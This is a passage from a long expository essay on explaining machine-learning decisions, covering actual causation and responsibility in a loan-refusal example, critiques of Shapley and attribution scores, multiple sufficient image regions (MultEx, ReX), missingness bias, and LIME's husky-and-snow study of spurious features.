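2. If the variables in those facts had taken some other values, the outcome would not have occurred. When checking this, we may hold any other variables at their actual values.
3. No smaller part of the combination meets the second condition.

Under the "or" rule, the short contract fails the second condition because the bank would still have refused the loan if the contract had been long, whether or not we hold ethnicity fixed. Ethnicity fails in the same way. If both had been different, the bank would have approved the loan, so the actual cause is the combination of the two. Chockler and Halpern reach the same conclusion about two arsonists who each drop a match in a forest when one match is enough to burn it down.

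Under the "and" rule, each feature is an actual cause by itself. In a model that contains only an output and inputs that don't affect one another, the actual causes correspond exactly to the minimal change sets.

Most people would say that each arsonist caused the fire. Halpern allows for this with the convention that part of a cause is also a cause. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) adopts the same convention. Its causal model of an image classifier has a variable for each pixel and one for the output, with none in between, so it can't represent pre-emption.

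Adding the hidden unit to the model changes the actual cause in network 2. The hidden unit there is at 0. If we hold it at 0 and make the contract long, the output falls to 0, so the short contract is an actual cause by itself. Changing only the applicant's ethnicity never lowers the output, so ethnicity is not part of any cause. The definition picks out Suzy in the same way, because we may hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the window. In network 1, holding the hidden unit at 0 keeps the output at 1, so the cause is still the combination.

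A third network also follows the "or" rule. It has two hidden units, max(0, *A* + *B*) and max(0, *A* + *B* − 1), and subtracts the second from the first. If we hold the second unit at its actual value of 1, changing either feature alone lowers the output to 0, so each feature is an actual cause. Three networks that make identical decisions thus yield three different answers. An auditor checking whether a bank discriminated would learn more from a network's decisions than from its internal arithmetic.

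The verdict also changes if one input affects another. Chockler and Halpern describe a model in which the output is equivalent to "*A* or *B*", but *A* always copies *B*. Suppose that employers give short contracts to every member of the penalised group and nobody else. If the applicant had belonged to another group, she would have had a long contract and got the loan, so her ethnicity is an actual cause by itself. A long contract alone would not have helped her, so her short contract is not a cause at all. The bank would then be explaining the refusal by something that guaranteed it but didn't cause it.

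Hana Chockler and Halpern also proposed a measure called the degree of responsibility. A feature's responsibility is 1/(1 + *k*), where *k* is the smallest number of other features that must first be changed, without altering the outcome, before changing this one alters it. Bertossi and colleagues describe Alice, a 30-year-old whose loan application a bank rejects because of recent inquiries into her credit history. Removing the inquiries would get her the loan only if her age were also changed to 35, so *k* is 1 and the inquiries have a responsibility of ½.

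In the loan example, each feature has a responsibility of ½ under "or" and 1 under "and", and an unused feature has 0. Responsibility therefore distinguishes these three cases, which neither masking nor Shapley values do. But a score of ½ doesn't show which other feature would have to change, so an applicant who learned only that her contract scored ½ would not know that her ethnicity was the other ground for refusal.

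### What a score can fail to show

Larger models with many-valued features have similar problems. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over a chosen set of reference inputs. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which averages the slope of the model's output along a path from a reference input to the actual one.

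Bilodeau and colleagues ask what someone can infer from such scores about the model's behaviour near the actual input, such as whether raising an applicant's income would raise the output. They prove that someone who sees only the scores can't be sure of doing better than random guessing. For any test based on the scores, the guaranteed rates of correct answers for the two possibilities add up to at most 100%, which is what a coin toss achieves.

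Suppose a model's only feature is income, and its output is 0.6 at the applicant's income and 0.5 on average. Completeness then fixes the score for income at 0.1, whether the output rises or falls as her income increases. We can give the score any other value by changing the outputs for much richer people, which changes the average but not the outputs near the applicant's income. A model with many features may depend on only one of them, and linearity then makes the scores behave in the same way.

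The theorem assumes that features have a range of values, so it doesn't apply directly to yes-or-no features like those in the "or" and "and" rules. It also assumes that some reference inputs lie outside the neighbourhood in question, and that the possible models include functions made of straight pieces, which ordinary neural networks can compute. The theorem concerns the worst case, and networks trained on real data might behave better.

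Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular and three image datasets, training ten networks on each. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods, such as taking the slope of the output at the actual input, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

People do draw the conclusions that the theorem shows to be unreliable. In a study of clinical trials that Bilodeau and colleagues discuss, researchers concluded from near-zero Shapley values that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the measured outcome.

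Sarpong and Commey defend attribution by arguing that every method relies on assumptions, so its scores are meaningful only relative to those assumptions, which researchers should report. This is good advice, but the theorem still applies even if the user knows the reference inputs. SHAP satisfies both of the theorem's requirements, and the theorem limits what people can infer from SHAP's scores. Sarpong and Commey wrongly describe it as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements.

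Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what we want to know and then querying the model directly. In one of their examples, someone wants to know whether changing ten features by 5% could move the output by more than 1%. If the output can't change faster than the inputs, about 20,000 queries are enough to detect such an effect more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. For two yes-or-no features, four queries are enough to learn the whole rule.

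### Credit for features that played no part

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, object to Shapley values on different grounds. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set and irrelevant otherwise. They show that irrelevant features can have nonzero Shapley values and that relevant features can have Shapley values of 0.

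One of their examples has the form of a loan rule. A bank approves employees with long contracts and self-employed people with savings, and refuses everyone else. It refuses an employee who has a short contract and savings. Being an employee with a short contract is the only minimal sufficient set for the refusal, so her savings are irrelevant. But if all eight combinations of features are equally likely, her savings get a score of +0.125. The same bank approves an employee with a long contract and savings. Being an employee gets a score of 0 here, although together with the long contract it was enough for approval.

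The score of +0.125 reflects how the refused applicant's savings could help her. If she became self-employed, she would get the loan, but only because she has savings. They made no difference to the actual decision. Huang and Marques-Silva can reply that people use these scores to explain the actual decision, and that an influential early paper on the method stated that any feature with no influence on it would score 0. A reader who took the second applicant's score of 0 to mean that her employment status didn't matter would be wrong.

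Their later paper, *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023), proves that such cases exist for any number of features above a small minimum. An irrelevant feature can even get the largest score. In one example, a classifier outputs 1 only if the fourth of its features is present and exactly one of the other three is absent. When all four are present, the output is 0, and the first three are enough to guarantee that. Each of those three scores −0.12, while the irrelevant fourth scores +0.17. The proofs assume yes-or-no features and equally likely inputs, and they don't establish how often trained models behave like this.

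*SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) extends the criticism beyond yes-or-no classifiers. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives a compact example with two features. If the first is present, the output is 1 regardless of the second. If the first is absent, the output is 1.5 with the second and −0.5 without it. When both are present, only removing the first can change the output, yet the first has a SHAP score of 0 and the second has a score of 0.25.

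The critics now object only to the value function *v*. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) replaces *v* but keeps Shapley's formula, and *The Explanation Game* (2025) attributes the earlier failures solely to the choice of *v*. In one corrected version, *v*(*S*) is 1 if the features in *S* are sufficient for the output and 0 if they are not. A feature then scores 0 exactly when it is irrelevant. These scores can be difficult to compute, since deciding whether a feature is relevant can itself be very hard.

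The corrected scores are still the same for "or" and "and". Under "or", each feature is sufficient alone, and under "and", only the pair is, so the calculation runs as before and every score is 0.5. A set of features is a change set exactly when the remaining features are not sufficient. So in any order of revealing the features, the feature that completes a sufficient set also completes a change set in the reverse order. Averaged over all orders, each feature's credit for guaranteeing the output therefore equals its credit for making a change possible. Whenever one rule's sufficient sets are another's change sets and vice versa, as with "or" and "and", the two rules have the same corrected scores.

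### Does a contrastive question reveal the hidden ground?

McDonnell's remedy is to ask why the bank refused the applicant rather than accepting her. He argues that the short contract alone can't be the answer, since the bank would still have refused her with a longer one, and that asking this may reveal the ethnic profiling. He also recommends stating what would have to change to get the other outcome. This applicant would need a longer contract and, absurdly, a different ethnicity.

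Under the "or" rule, if a contrastive answer has to describe a change that would produce the foil, every correct answer mentions ethnicity, because the only minimal change set contains both features. A tool that holds ethnicity fixed, because nobody can act on advice to change it, would find no successful change, which should at least make someone suspicious.

But some accounts of contrastive explanation don't require a complete change. Miller's definition accepts "because the contract was short", since a short contract is part of a cause of refusal and a long one could be part of a cause of approval. Lipton's difference condition also accepts it if we compare the applicant with someone from another group who had a long contract and got the loan. The example of the spider's eight legs raised the same problem.

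The remedy can also conflict with McDonnell's other advice, to prefer robust causes, those that would still have produced the outcome in a wide range of circumstances. Under "or", a short contract leads to refusal whatever the applicant's ethnicity, so it is very robust. Her ethnicity is equally robust, but someone looking for one robust cause could stop after finding the contract.

Under the "and" rule, the contrastive question fails to reveal the bias even if the answer must describe a complete change. "Refused rather than accepted because the contract was short" is then correct, since a longer contract would have got her the loan. But this answer leaves out ethnicity, and the bank would have approved her despite the short contract if her ethnicity had not counted against her. Whether a question reveals the bias can therefore depend on which rule the bank uses, and the applicant doesn't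 know that.

She could ask for two explanations, one giving a set of facts that was enough for the refusal and the other a change that would have been enough for approval. Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues (2025) take a similar approach in *Why this and not that?*, computing causes for both outcomes and comparing them. Under the "or" rule, the change would have to include ethnicity, and under the "and" rule, the facts that were enough for refusal would include it. At least one of the explanations therefore reveals the bias under either rule.

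Even this can fail when there is a third feature. For the high-risk credit applicant described earlier, any two of three facts were enough for the label, and changing any two would have reversed it. A tool could name income and expenses in both explanations and omit the third fact, the unsecured loan.

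## The tennis racket and the player's shorts: several sufficient parts of one image

A tool that prints only one sufficient set can leave out another, and one remedy is to ask for several. *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and Kroening, 2023) describes MultEx, a program that does this for images.

One of the photographs tested with MultEx shows a tennis player. ResNet50, a widely used neural network for labelling images, labels it "racket". MultEx found three parts of the photograph that each get this label with the rest masked. Two of them include part of the racket, but the third is a piece of the player's shorts. On a scale from 0 to 1, the network's confidence in the label was about 0.23 for each racket region and 0.25 for the shorts.

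Someone who saw only the racket region would probably conclude that the network had recognised the racket. But the player's shorts alone are sufficient for the label "racket", which suggests that the network also relies on what tennis players wear. If so, it might give the same label to a player without a racket. Chockler and colleagues call this finding concerning, and a tool that returns a single region could miss it.

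### What "sufficient" means for an image

They define an explanation as a minimal set of pixels that keeps the network's top label when every other pixel is set to a fixed masking colour. In the loan examples, a sufficient set had to fix the output whatever values the other features took. Here the other pixels take only one alternative value, the mask. Sufficiency is therefore much easier to check, since it takes one run of the network, but it establishes much less.

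In an example from Kelly and Chockler, ResNet50 labels a photograph "ladybug" and gives the same label to a small set of its pixels alone. Adding at most 20 more pixels from the photograph to that set changes the label to "eft", a young newt. So adding more of the picture can change the label, even though the whole picture gets the original one.

The loan applicant with two sufficient grounds for refusal would certainly still be refused if one of them disappeared. This doesn't necessarily hold for the tennis photograph. The network labels the shorts "racket" against a plain background, but it might not give that label to the full photograph with only the racket masked, which would have to be tested.

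MultEx searches for sufficient regions by estimating how much each pixel matters. Chockler and colleagues measure this by the pixel's degree of responsibility. In the bank example, the short contract's degree of responsibility was ½ when either ground alone was enough for refusal, and 1 when the bank refused only if both grounds were present.

MultEx builds on an earlier program, ReX. *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) describes ReX using "sufficient responsibility" instead. A pixel's score is 1 divided by the number of pixels in the smallest explanation that contains it, or 0 if no explanation does. This reverses the scores in the loan example, where a short contract that is enough alone now scores 1 and one that is enough only together with ethnicity scores ½. A high score therefore means that a pixel belongs to a small sufficient set, the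 kind ReX searches for.

### How MultEx searches

Computing exact explanations would take far too long for a real image, so MultEx approximates them in four steps: ranking, searching, minimising and separating.

ReX ranks the pixels by cutting the image at random into four rectangles and running the network on the combinations of visible and masked rectangles. A rectangle that is enough alone gets a responsibility of 1, and two that are enough only together get ½ each. ReX then cuts the useful rectangles into four again. If two rectangles are needed together, it keeps one visible while cutting up the other. It stops when the pieces contain fewer than ten pixels or all four have the same responsibility. Because an unlucky first cut can distort the result, ReX repeats the process from 20 random starts and averages the scores into a map of the image, with peaks over the pixels that matter most.

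To search the map, MultEx places a circle at random and shows the network only the pixels inside it. If the network doesn't return the original label, MultEx enlarges the circle. If a few enlargements don't work, it resets the circle to its original size and moves it nearby, favouring places with a higher average responsibility. Since the circles start in different places, they can settle on lower peaks as well as the highest one.

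A circle that gets the right label usually includes pixels that aren't needed. To minimise the region, MultEx starts from a fully masked image and adds the circle's pixels in order of responsibility until the network outputs that label again.

Finally, the user chooses how much two regions may overlap, and MultEx returns the largest set of the regions it found in which no two overlap more than that. By default, it looks for up to ten regions.

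This search can miss regions, especially when the pixels that work together are scattered across the image. A part of the picture may therefore have played a role even if it isn't on the list.

The full list can also be too long to be useful. Suppose a classifier labels an image "green" if at least half its pixels are green, and masked pixels are replaced with black. In an all-green image of four pixels, any two pixels are enough for the label and no single pixel is, so there are six explanations. With 100 pixels, there are about 10<sup>29</sup>.

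No classifier can give an image with this many pixels more minimal explanations than the green image has. One minimal explanation can never contain another, and Emanuel Sperner proved that a collection of subsets of *n* things, none containing another, can be no larger than the number of ways to choose half of the things (rounding down if *n* is odd). The green image reaches this limit. It has about 10<sup>29</sup> minimal explanations, but at most two of them can be chosen without any sharing a pixel.

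### How common alternatives are

Chockler and colleagues ran MultEx on 3,923 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 possible labels, and allowed no overlap between regions. With ResNet50, MultEx most often found three regions in a photograph, and it found only one in 333 of the photographs.

They then required each region to keep at least 90% of the network's confidence in the original image. The number of photographs with only one region rose to 2,052. The change was even larger for ConvNeXt, a more recent network. The table gives the share of photographs for which MultEx found only one region:

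| Network | Any confidence | At least 90% of the original confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet50 | 8% | 52% |
| ConvNeXt | 2% | 87% |
| Vision transformer | 69% | 95% |

With ConvNeXt, nearly every image has alternative sufficient regions if a region only has to produce the right label, but few images do if it must also preserve the model's confidence. Chockler and colleagues infer that a few pixels are enough for ConvNeXt to assign a label, but that confidence in the label requires many.

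The right threshold depends on what the user wants explained. If it is the label, any region that gets the label qualifies, even if only by a very small margin. Kelly and Chockler show a photograph that ResNet50 labels "washbasin" with a confidence of 0.6. A small region of it gets the same label with a confidence of only 0.04, which can be the highest score when there are 1,000 labels. It seems doubtful that this region alone explains the network's label for the whole photograph.

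Regions also have to be larger to reach the stricter threshold, so fewer of them fit into an image without overlapping. Some of the alternatives that disappear from the count may still exist but share pixels with another region.

### The earlier method

Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) had already looked for several sufficient regions in *One Explanation is Not Enough*. Their method, structured attention graphs (SAG), divides an image into 49 square patches. It starts from the patches that another tool rates as important and adds one patch at a time, keeping the most promising combinations, until a combination gives the classifier 90% of its confidence on the full image.

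Shitole and colleagues tested an older network called VGGNet on ImageNet photographs. Their widest search found only one region for 79% of the images when regions could not overlap, and for 59% when two regions could share a patch. They also report an average of about two non-overlapping regions per image, which is hard to reconcile with the 79%.

SAG then displays up to three regions and shows how the classifier's confidence drops as patches are removed from each. In a test, 60 students saw two partly hidden versions of a photograph and guessed which would get the higher confidence. Those with SAG got 8.6 out of 10 right on average. Those with one of two ordinary heatmaps, which colour an image by importance, got 5.3 or 5.4, little better than guessing. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) suggests that a heatmap may have misled people into focusing on a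 single explanation.

That is plausible, but besides several regions, SAG users also saw the drops in confidence, which are close to a direct answer to the test question. Another group saw the regions without the drops and scored significantly lower than those who saw both.

Chockler and colleagues object that SAG accepts a region if the original label's confidence is high enough, even if another label scores higher. This rarely matters at the usual 90% threshold, where the original label scored highest in 94% of SAG's explanations for ResNet50 on ImageNet. With the threshold near zero, it scored highest in only 2%, and in one case it ranked 831st.

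They also say that MultEx finds more explanations than SAG. With both programs at 90%, MultEx found several regions for 48% of the ImageNet photographs on ResNet50, against 30% for SAG. But SAG found several regions for more photographs on ConvNeXt and the vision transformer. Neither program's count reliably estimates how many alternatives a network has.

A common test of explanation tools also penalizes those that reveal several sufficient regions. It deletes pixels in order of importance and rewards the tool if the network's confidence drops quickly. Chockler and colleagues discuss a photograph of a starfish with four separate regions that are each enough for the label. Confidence drops slowly because the network can still use the other regions after losing the first. ReX therefore scores worse on the starfish than on a photograph of a bison with only one such region, although its map of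 the starfish correctly shows all four.

### Is it the shorts or the mask?

The main objection to all these methods is that networks learn from ordinary photographs, not from fragments on a blank background, so the mask itself may partly cause a network's response to a masked image.

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, named this problem missingness bias. When they blacked out square patches at random, ResNet-50 increasingly predicted labels such as "maze" and "crossword puzzle". They also ran LIME, an attribution tool that hides parts of an image, with eight masking colours. The parts LIME ranked most important for ResNet-50 changed with the colour, and overlapped little more than random selections would.

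Vision transformers partly avoid this problem. They process an image as a set of patches, so a program can leave patches out instead of colouring them in. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) shows partly masked photographs that ResNet-50 mislabels but vision transformers label correctly when the masked patches are left out. However, leaving patches out can only remove whole patches, while MultEx's regions can have any shape.

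In these experiments, masking usually made the network stop predicting the correct label. This should make sufficient regions harder to find, so MultEx could miss real alternatives. But a mask can also add evidence for the label, as a black background might for "crossword puzzle". If a fully masked image already gets the original label, the empty set is by definition the only explanation.

Some of MultEx's regions may also be accidents of a particular mask, because MultEx tries many masked images and keeps those that get the right label. Its regions cover only about 8% of an image on average, yet ResNet-50's labels became largely unrelated to the photograph once Jain and colleagues masked a quarter of it.

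Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025), in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, accept that almost every image masked by ReX is unlike the training data. But they argue that networks still label such images sensibly, and that the regions ReX finds almost always overlap the outline a person has drawn around the object. If the regions were mostly accidents, they would be scattered across the picture. The overlap is decent evidence for ReX's top-ranked regions, but not for the shorts, which are suspicious because they lie outside the racket.

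In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) kept only the pixels that mattered most to a network, 5% of each image in a dataset of small pictures and 10% in ImageNet, and trained new networks on these alone. The new networks were almost as accurate as the original on test images masked in the same way. Since they had been trained on masked images, the test images were not unfamiliar to them, so the remaining pixels must have carried real information about the labels, even when people couldn't interpret them.

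One weakness is that the original network chose which pixels to keep, so the shape of the mask might itself have revealed the label. The pixels also worked poorly for other networks. One network labelled 94.8% of its own 5% selections correctly, but a second network of the same design, trained separately, labelled only 25.8% of them correctly. A sufficient region therefore seems to tell us more about the network that chose it than about the picture.

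The problem also occurs in medical images. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) shows a brain scan that a vision transformer correctly labels "tumor". Blacking out irrelevant parts of the scan changes the label to "healthy", although the tumour is still visible. A search for sufficient regions would reject the part left visible, and a user might wrongly conclude that the network couldn't recognise the tumour from it.

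They measure the bias by comparing how often the network gives each label to masked and unmasked images. Not all of this difference is bias, because a network should label images "healthy" more often when the mask hides the tumour. But the difference persists when they avoid masking the central patches, where tumours are most likely to be.

A remedy called MCal leaves the network unchanged and corrects its scores for masked images. It replaces the list of scores **z** with *W***z** + **b**, where *W* and **b** are fitted so that masked images get the labels the network gave to the unmasked ones. On medical images, text and tables, MCal often reduced the measured bias at least as much as retraining the whole network did.

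With this correction, a search like MultEx's could find regions that are sufficient for the corrected network but not for the one that made the decision, because MCal learns to restore the original label even when the mask has hidden the evidence for it. MCal may also be difficult to use with ImageNet's 1,000 labels, because *W* would have a million entries. Sridhar and colleagues warn of overfitting when there are many labels and suggest using fewer adjustable numbers.

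A simpler check is to vary the mask. Kelly and Chockler define a stricter kind of explanation, for which the classifier must give the same label under every masking in a chosen collection. The collection can include placing the region on another photograph. If the classifier still labelled the shorts "racket" on a blurred background, on grey and on a picture of a kitchen, the mask would be an unlikely cause of the label.

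### Regions that are both sufficient and necessary

Kelly and Chockler also call a region necessary if masking only that region changes the label. They define a complete explanation as a minimal region that is both sufficient and necessary.

In the ladybug photograph, the network labels the complete region on its own "ladybug" and the rest of the image "leaf beetle". In the washbasin photograph, it labels the rest "toilet seat". These second labels give the user some idea of what the network detects in a picture when the main evidence for its first label is removed.

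The network's confidence is about 0.76 for the complete region of the washbasin and 0.6 for the whole photograph, so some of the remaining pixels must lower it. Kelly and Chockler use the term "adjustment pixels" for the pixels that bring the confidence back to its original value. With these included, the region covers 82% of the photograph. Across three networks and three collections of images, ReX needed about 4% of an image on average to reproduce the label, but about 53% for a complete explanation with the original confidence.

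A racket region would not be a complete explanation if the network still labeled the tennis photograph "racket" with that region masked. The program would have to add pixels to the region until masking all of it changed the label. If showing the network more of a picture never made it drop a label, every complete explanation would have to include some of the shorts, because the shorts would keep the label if they were left fully visible. The ladybug example shows that real networks don't always behave this way, so a complete explanation could omit the shorts.

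A complete explanation also doesn't show how its parts work together. In the loan example, it consists of the contract and ethnicity, whether the bank would have refused for either one alone or only for both together. Likewise, a region containing the racket and the shorts would show that both may matter, but the user would still need the separate regions to see that the shorts alone can produce the label.

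## The husky on snow: explanations of classifiers that use spurious features

In the best-known example of a classifier with a spurious feature, the researchers built the fault in deliberately, whereas nobody intended ResNet50 to respond to a tennis player's shorts. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, which they chose so that every wolf had snow in the background and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, it output "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, pose or position.

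They wanted to know whether people would notice the fault and whether explanations from LIME, a tool introduced in the same paper, would help.

### How LIME explains a prediction

LIME stands for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". It is model-agnostic because it needs only the classifier's outputs, and local because it approximates the classifier's behaviour near one input. It explains the label of a photograph in five steps:

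1. It divides the photograph into patches of adjoining, similar pixels.
2. It makes many copies, each with a random selection of patches greyed out.
3. It runs the classifier on every copy and records the probability of the label.
4. It gives more weight to copies that are closer to the original.
5. It picks a limited number of patches and gives each a score, so that the total for the patches visible in a copy comes as close as possible to the classifier's output for that copy.

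The scores minimise Σ π(*z*) [*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z′*)]². Here *z* is a copy, *z′* lists its visible patches, *f*(*z*) is the classifier's output and *g*(*z′*) is the visible patches' total score. The weight π(*z*) = exp(−*D*²/σ²) shrinks as the copy's distance *D* from the original grows, and σ sets how fast. The user then sees the patches with positive scores.

Suppose a classifier gives "wolf" a probability of 0.9 when a patch of snow is visible and 0.1 when that patch is greyed out, whether or not the patch with the dog is visible. A constant of 0.1 plus scores of 0.8 for the snow and 0 for the dog reproduces every output exactly, so LIME highlights only the snow.

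LIME can only hide patches, so it can't represent a property of the whole picture. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia photographs "retro". Hiding one patch leaves the others sepia, so no patch stands out. The grey used to cover patches may also change the output, a problem called missingness bias that searches for sufficient regions share.

### Before and after the explanation

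The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's predictions. Eight predictions were correct, but the classifier had labelled a husky on snow "wolf" and a wolf without snow "husky". The students said whether they would trust the classifier in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. Then they saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered again. Three evaluators judged whether each answer mentioned snow or the background, and their majority judgement was final.

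| | Before explanations | After explanations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

No comparison group looked at the photographs a second time without explanations, so some of the change may come from the second look. But a second look alone seems unlikely to have raised the number who mentioned snow from 12 to 25.

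It is harder to say how far the result carries over to other faults. The snow was large and easy to name, it appeared in the pictures the students saw, and the classifier used almost nothing else. A student who read the explanation exhaustively, as "the snow and nothing but the snow", was close to the truth because of how Ribeiro and colleagues had chosen the training photographs. A map of one photograph could look the same even if the classifier also used the shape of the muzzle in photographs without snow.

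"Snow" is also too specific, as "scarlet" is for the pigeon. The classifier responded to other light backgrounds too, so a student who blamed snow might wrongly expect the classifier to recognise a husky on pale sand. LIME's map marks a region of the picture, and the reader has to decide which property of that region mattered.

Another example in the same paper involved a fault nobody had planted. A classifier sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and got 94% of the test messages right. LIME highlighted words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. The classifier was right on only 57.3% of a new collection of web pages about religion. A version trained without many of these words got 69.0% of the web pages right, but its accuracy on the original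 test messages was lower, at 88.6%.

So LIME can expose a real shortcut that improves a classifier's score on ordinary tests. This was easier here because the suspicious words were in the messages and clearly had nothing to do with religion.

### When nobody knows what to look for

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied users who don't have that help. They imagine an engineer who receives a network for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays. She doesn't know that it relies on a tag one hospital puts on its images.

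They planted three signals in training images: a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes and a blurred background. The images came from collections of hand X-rays sorted by bone age, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. Each signal was paired with a single label, such as "pre-puberty" for the hand X-rays. To confirm that a network had learned the shortcut, they added the signal to images that the network had given other labels. They counted the network as a shortcut model if more than 85% of these images switched to the signal's label, and as normal if fewer than 10% switched for every signal.

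They then tested four methods that produce heatmaps. Three of them (gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients) use the slope of the output with respect to each pixel, and guided backpropagation alters how that slope is calculated. To compare two heatmaps, they used a standard measure of visual similarity on which 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate and above 0.75 high. These are the average results for the tag on the hand X-rays:

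| Heatmaps compared | First three methods | Guided backpropagation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shortcut model on tagged images, and an ideal map marking only the tag | 0.65–0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal model on tagged images, and the same ideal map | 0.46–0.56 | 0.61 |
| Shortcut model and normal model, both on untagged images | 0.35–0.39 | 0.75 |

The first row shows that the heatmaps highlighted the tag when it was in the image and the network used it. But the second row is not much lower, so the heatmaps often highlighted the tag even when the network didn't use it. Someone who sees a highlighted tag can't be sure that it affected the label.

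The third row represents an engineer who has only untagged images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps would not alert her to the shortcut. This is convincing for guided backpropagation, because the two networks' maps look much alike. For the other methods, the similarity is weak on the paper's own scale, so learning the shortcut did change the maps. But the engineer has only one network, so she can't make this comparison. She would have to recognise from an unusual map of a hand that the network had learned to use a tag she had never seen.

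*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) addresses the same situation with a measure whose scores are meant to be comparable across all types of explanation. It reaches the milder conclusion that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown spurious correlations.

When the background was blurred, all four heatmap methods did poorly at showing that the network relied on the blur. This resembles the sepia example, because blur is a property of a large area, and a heatmap of that area doesn't show which of its properties the network used.

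A heatmap that shows no shortcut is good evidence against one only if a shortcut would probably have shown up. These experiments give several reasons to doubt that, and LIME's arithmetic gives another, since a shortcut can look unimportant because the picture contains it twice. Suppose either of two patches of snow is enough for the label "wolf", just as either ground was enough to refuse the loan, so the output is 1 if at least one patch is visible and 0 otherwise. If all four combinations are equally common and each hidden patch halves a copy's weight, the best linear fit (with a constant) gives each patch a score of ⅓. If each hidden patch cuts the weight to a tenth, each patch scores only 1/11. A single patch that decided the label alone would score 1 in both cases.

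Adebayo and colleagues tested two other kinds of explanation. TCAV measures how strongly a label's score responds to a concept that the user defines with example images. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but it was less reliable for the blur. When they compared only its scores for clinical concepts, such as the finger joints and the wrist, they found no significant difference between the shortcut model and the normal one. The second method ranks training images by their influence on the result for a given image. Tagged training images moved up the ranking, but someone first had to choose a tagged image to explain.

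In a final experiment, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Among those who had no warning about spurious signals, the median rating for the shortcut model was 4 without explanations and 3 with any of three kinds of explanation. The explanations made people more cautious, but only lowered the rating to the middle of the scale. Showing people influential training images also lowered the rating of the normal model from 4 to 3, so some of their caution was not specific to the shortcut model. Among people who knew about possible spurious signals, only those who saw TCAV's results rejected the shortcut model, with a median rating of 2.

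In the husky experiment, the graduate students could see the snow in the photographs, and both of the classifier's mistakes suggested that it was relying on snow. They were also asked how the classifier told the animals apart, and almost half guessed snow before seeing LIME's explanations.

### A red square that isn't there

A heatmap of an image can't highlight something that the image doesn't contain, even if its absence decided the label. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) trained a network to tell sheep from cows. They put a red square in the bottom right corner of the training images of sheep and left the test images unaltered. The network learned to identify sheep by the square, so it often labelled the sheep in the test images as cows.

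In one of these mistakes, the network labelled a sheep as a cow because the square was absent. Grad-CAM, a common heatmap method, mainly highlighted the sheep, so a reader would probably conclude that the network had mistaken the animal itself for a cow. The missing square works like a pertinent negative, where the absence of something supports the label. A tool that could only hide parts of the test image would never reveal this.

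Bacha and George look for the cause in the training images instead. Training on an image shifts the network's weights in some direction. Their method compares that direction with the one that training on the correctly labelled test image would produce. If the two directions are close, training on the training image should improve the result for the test image. The method then calculates which pixels of the training image most affect this comparison. For the misclassified sheep, the most influential training images showed sheep with the red square, and their heatmaps highlighted the square.

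They checked the heatmaps on a different set of small photographs. They kept only 10% of a training image's pixels, trained the network for one more step on what remained, and measured the error on the test image. The error fell by 0.156 on average when they kept the pixels with the highest scores, and by 0.083 when they kept random ones. This supports the method, but the sheep experiment is an easy test of its practical value, because anyone who looked through the training images would have noticed a red square on the sheep.

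### A high score for a feature unrelated to the label

The opposite mistake is to conclude from a highlighted feature that the network uses a shortcut. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, describe suppressor variables, features that have no statistical association with the label but help a model interpret other features. In their example, a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. But blood pressure normally rises with age, so a model can predict the disease better by adjusting for age.

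Suppose normal blood pressure is 100 plus half the patient's age, and the disease depends only on how far a patient is above normal. A model subtracts the normal value from the reading and outputs "high risk" if the difference is more than 20. A 40-year-old with a reading of 145 has a normal value of 120, so she is 25 above normal and the model labels her "high risk". If the average patient is 50, her age adds 5 to the difference compared with the average age. A counterfactual explanation could also be that the model would have labelled her "low risk" at 60, because she would have been only 15 above normal.

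Both explanations are correct about the model. But age doesn't predict the disease, and a doctor who knows that may reject a good model because age scored so high. The patient's label also wouldn't change if she grew older in the usual way. By 60, her reading would have risen to 155, still 25 above normal. The counterfactual is true only if someone changes the age in her record and leaves the reading unchanged.

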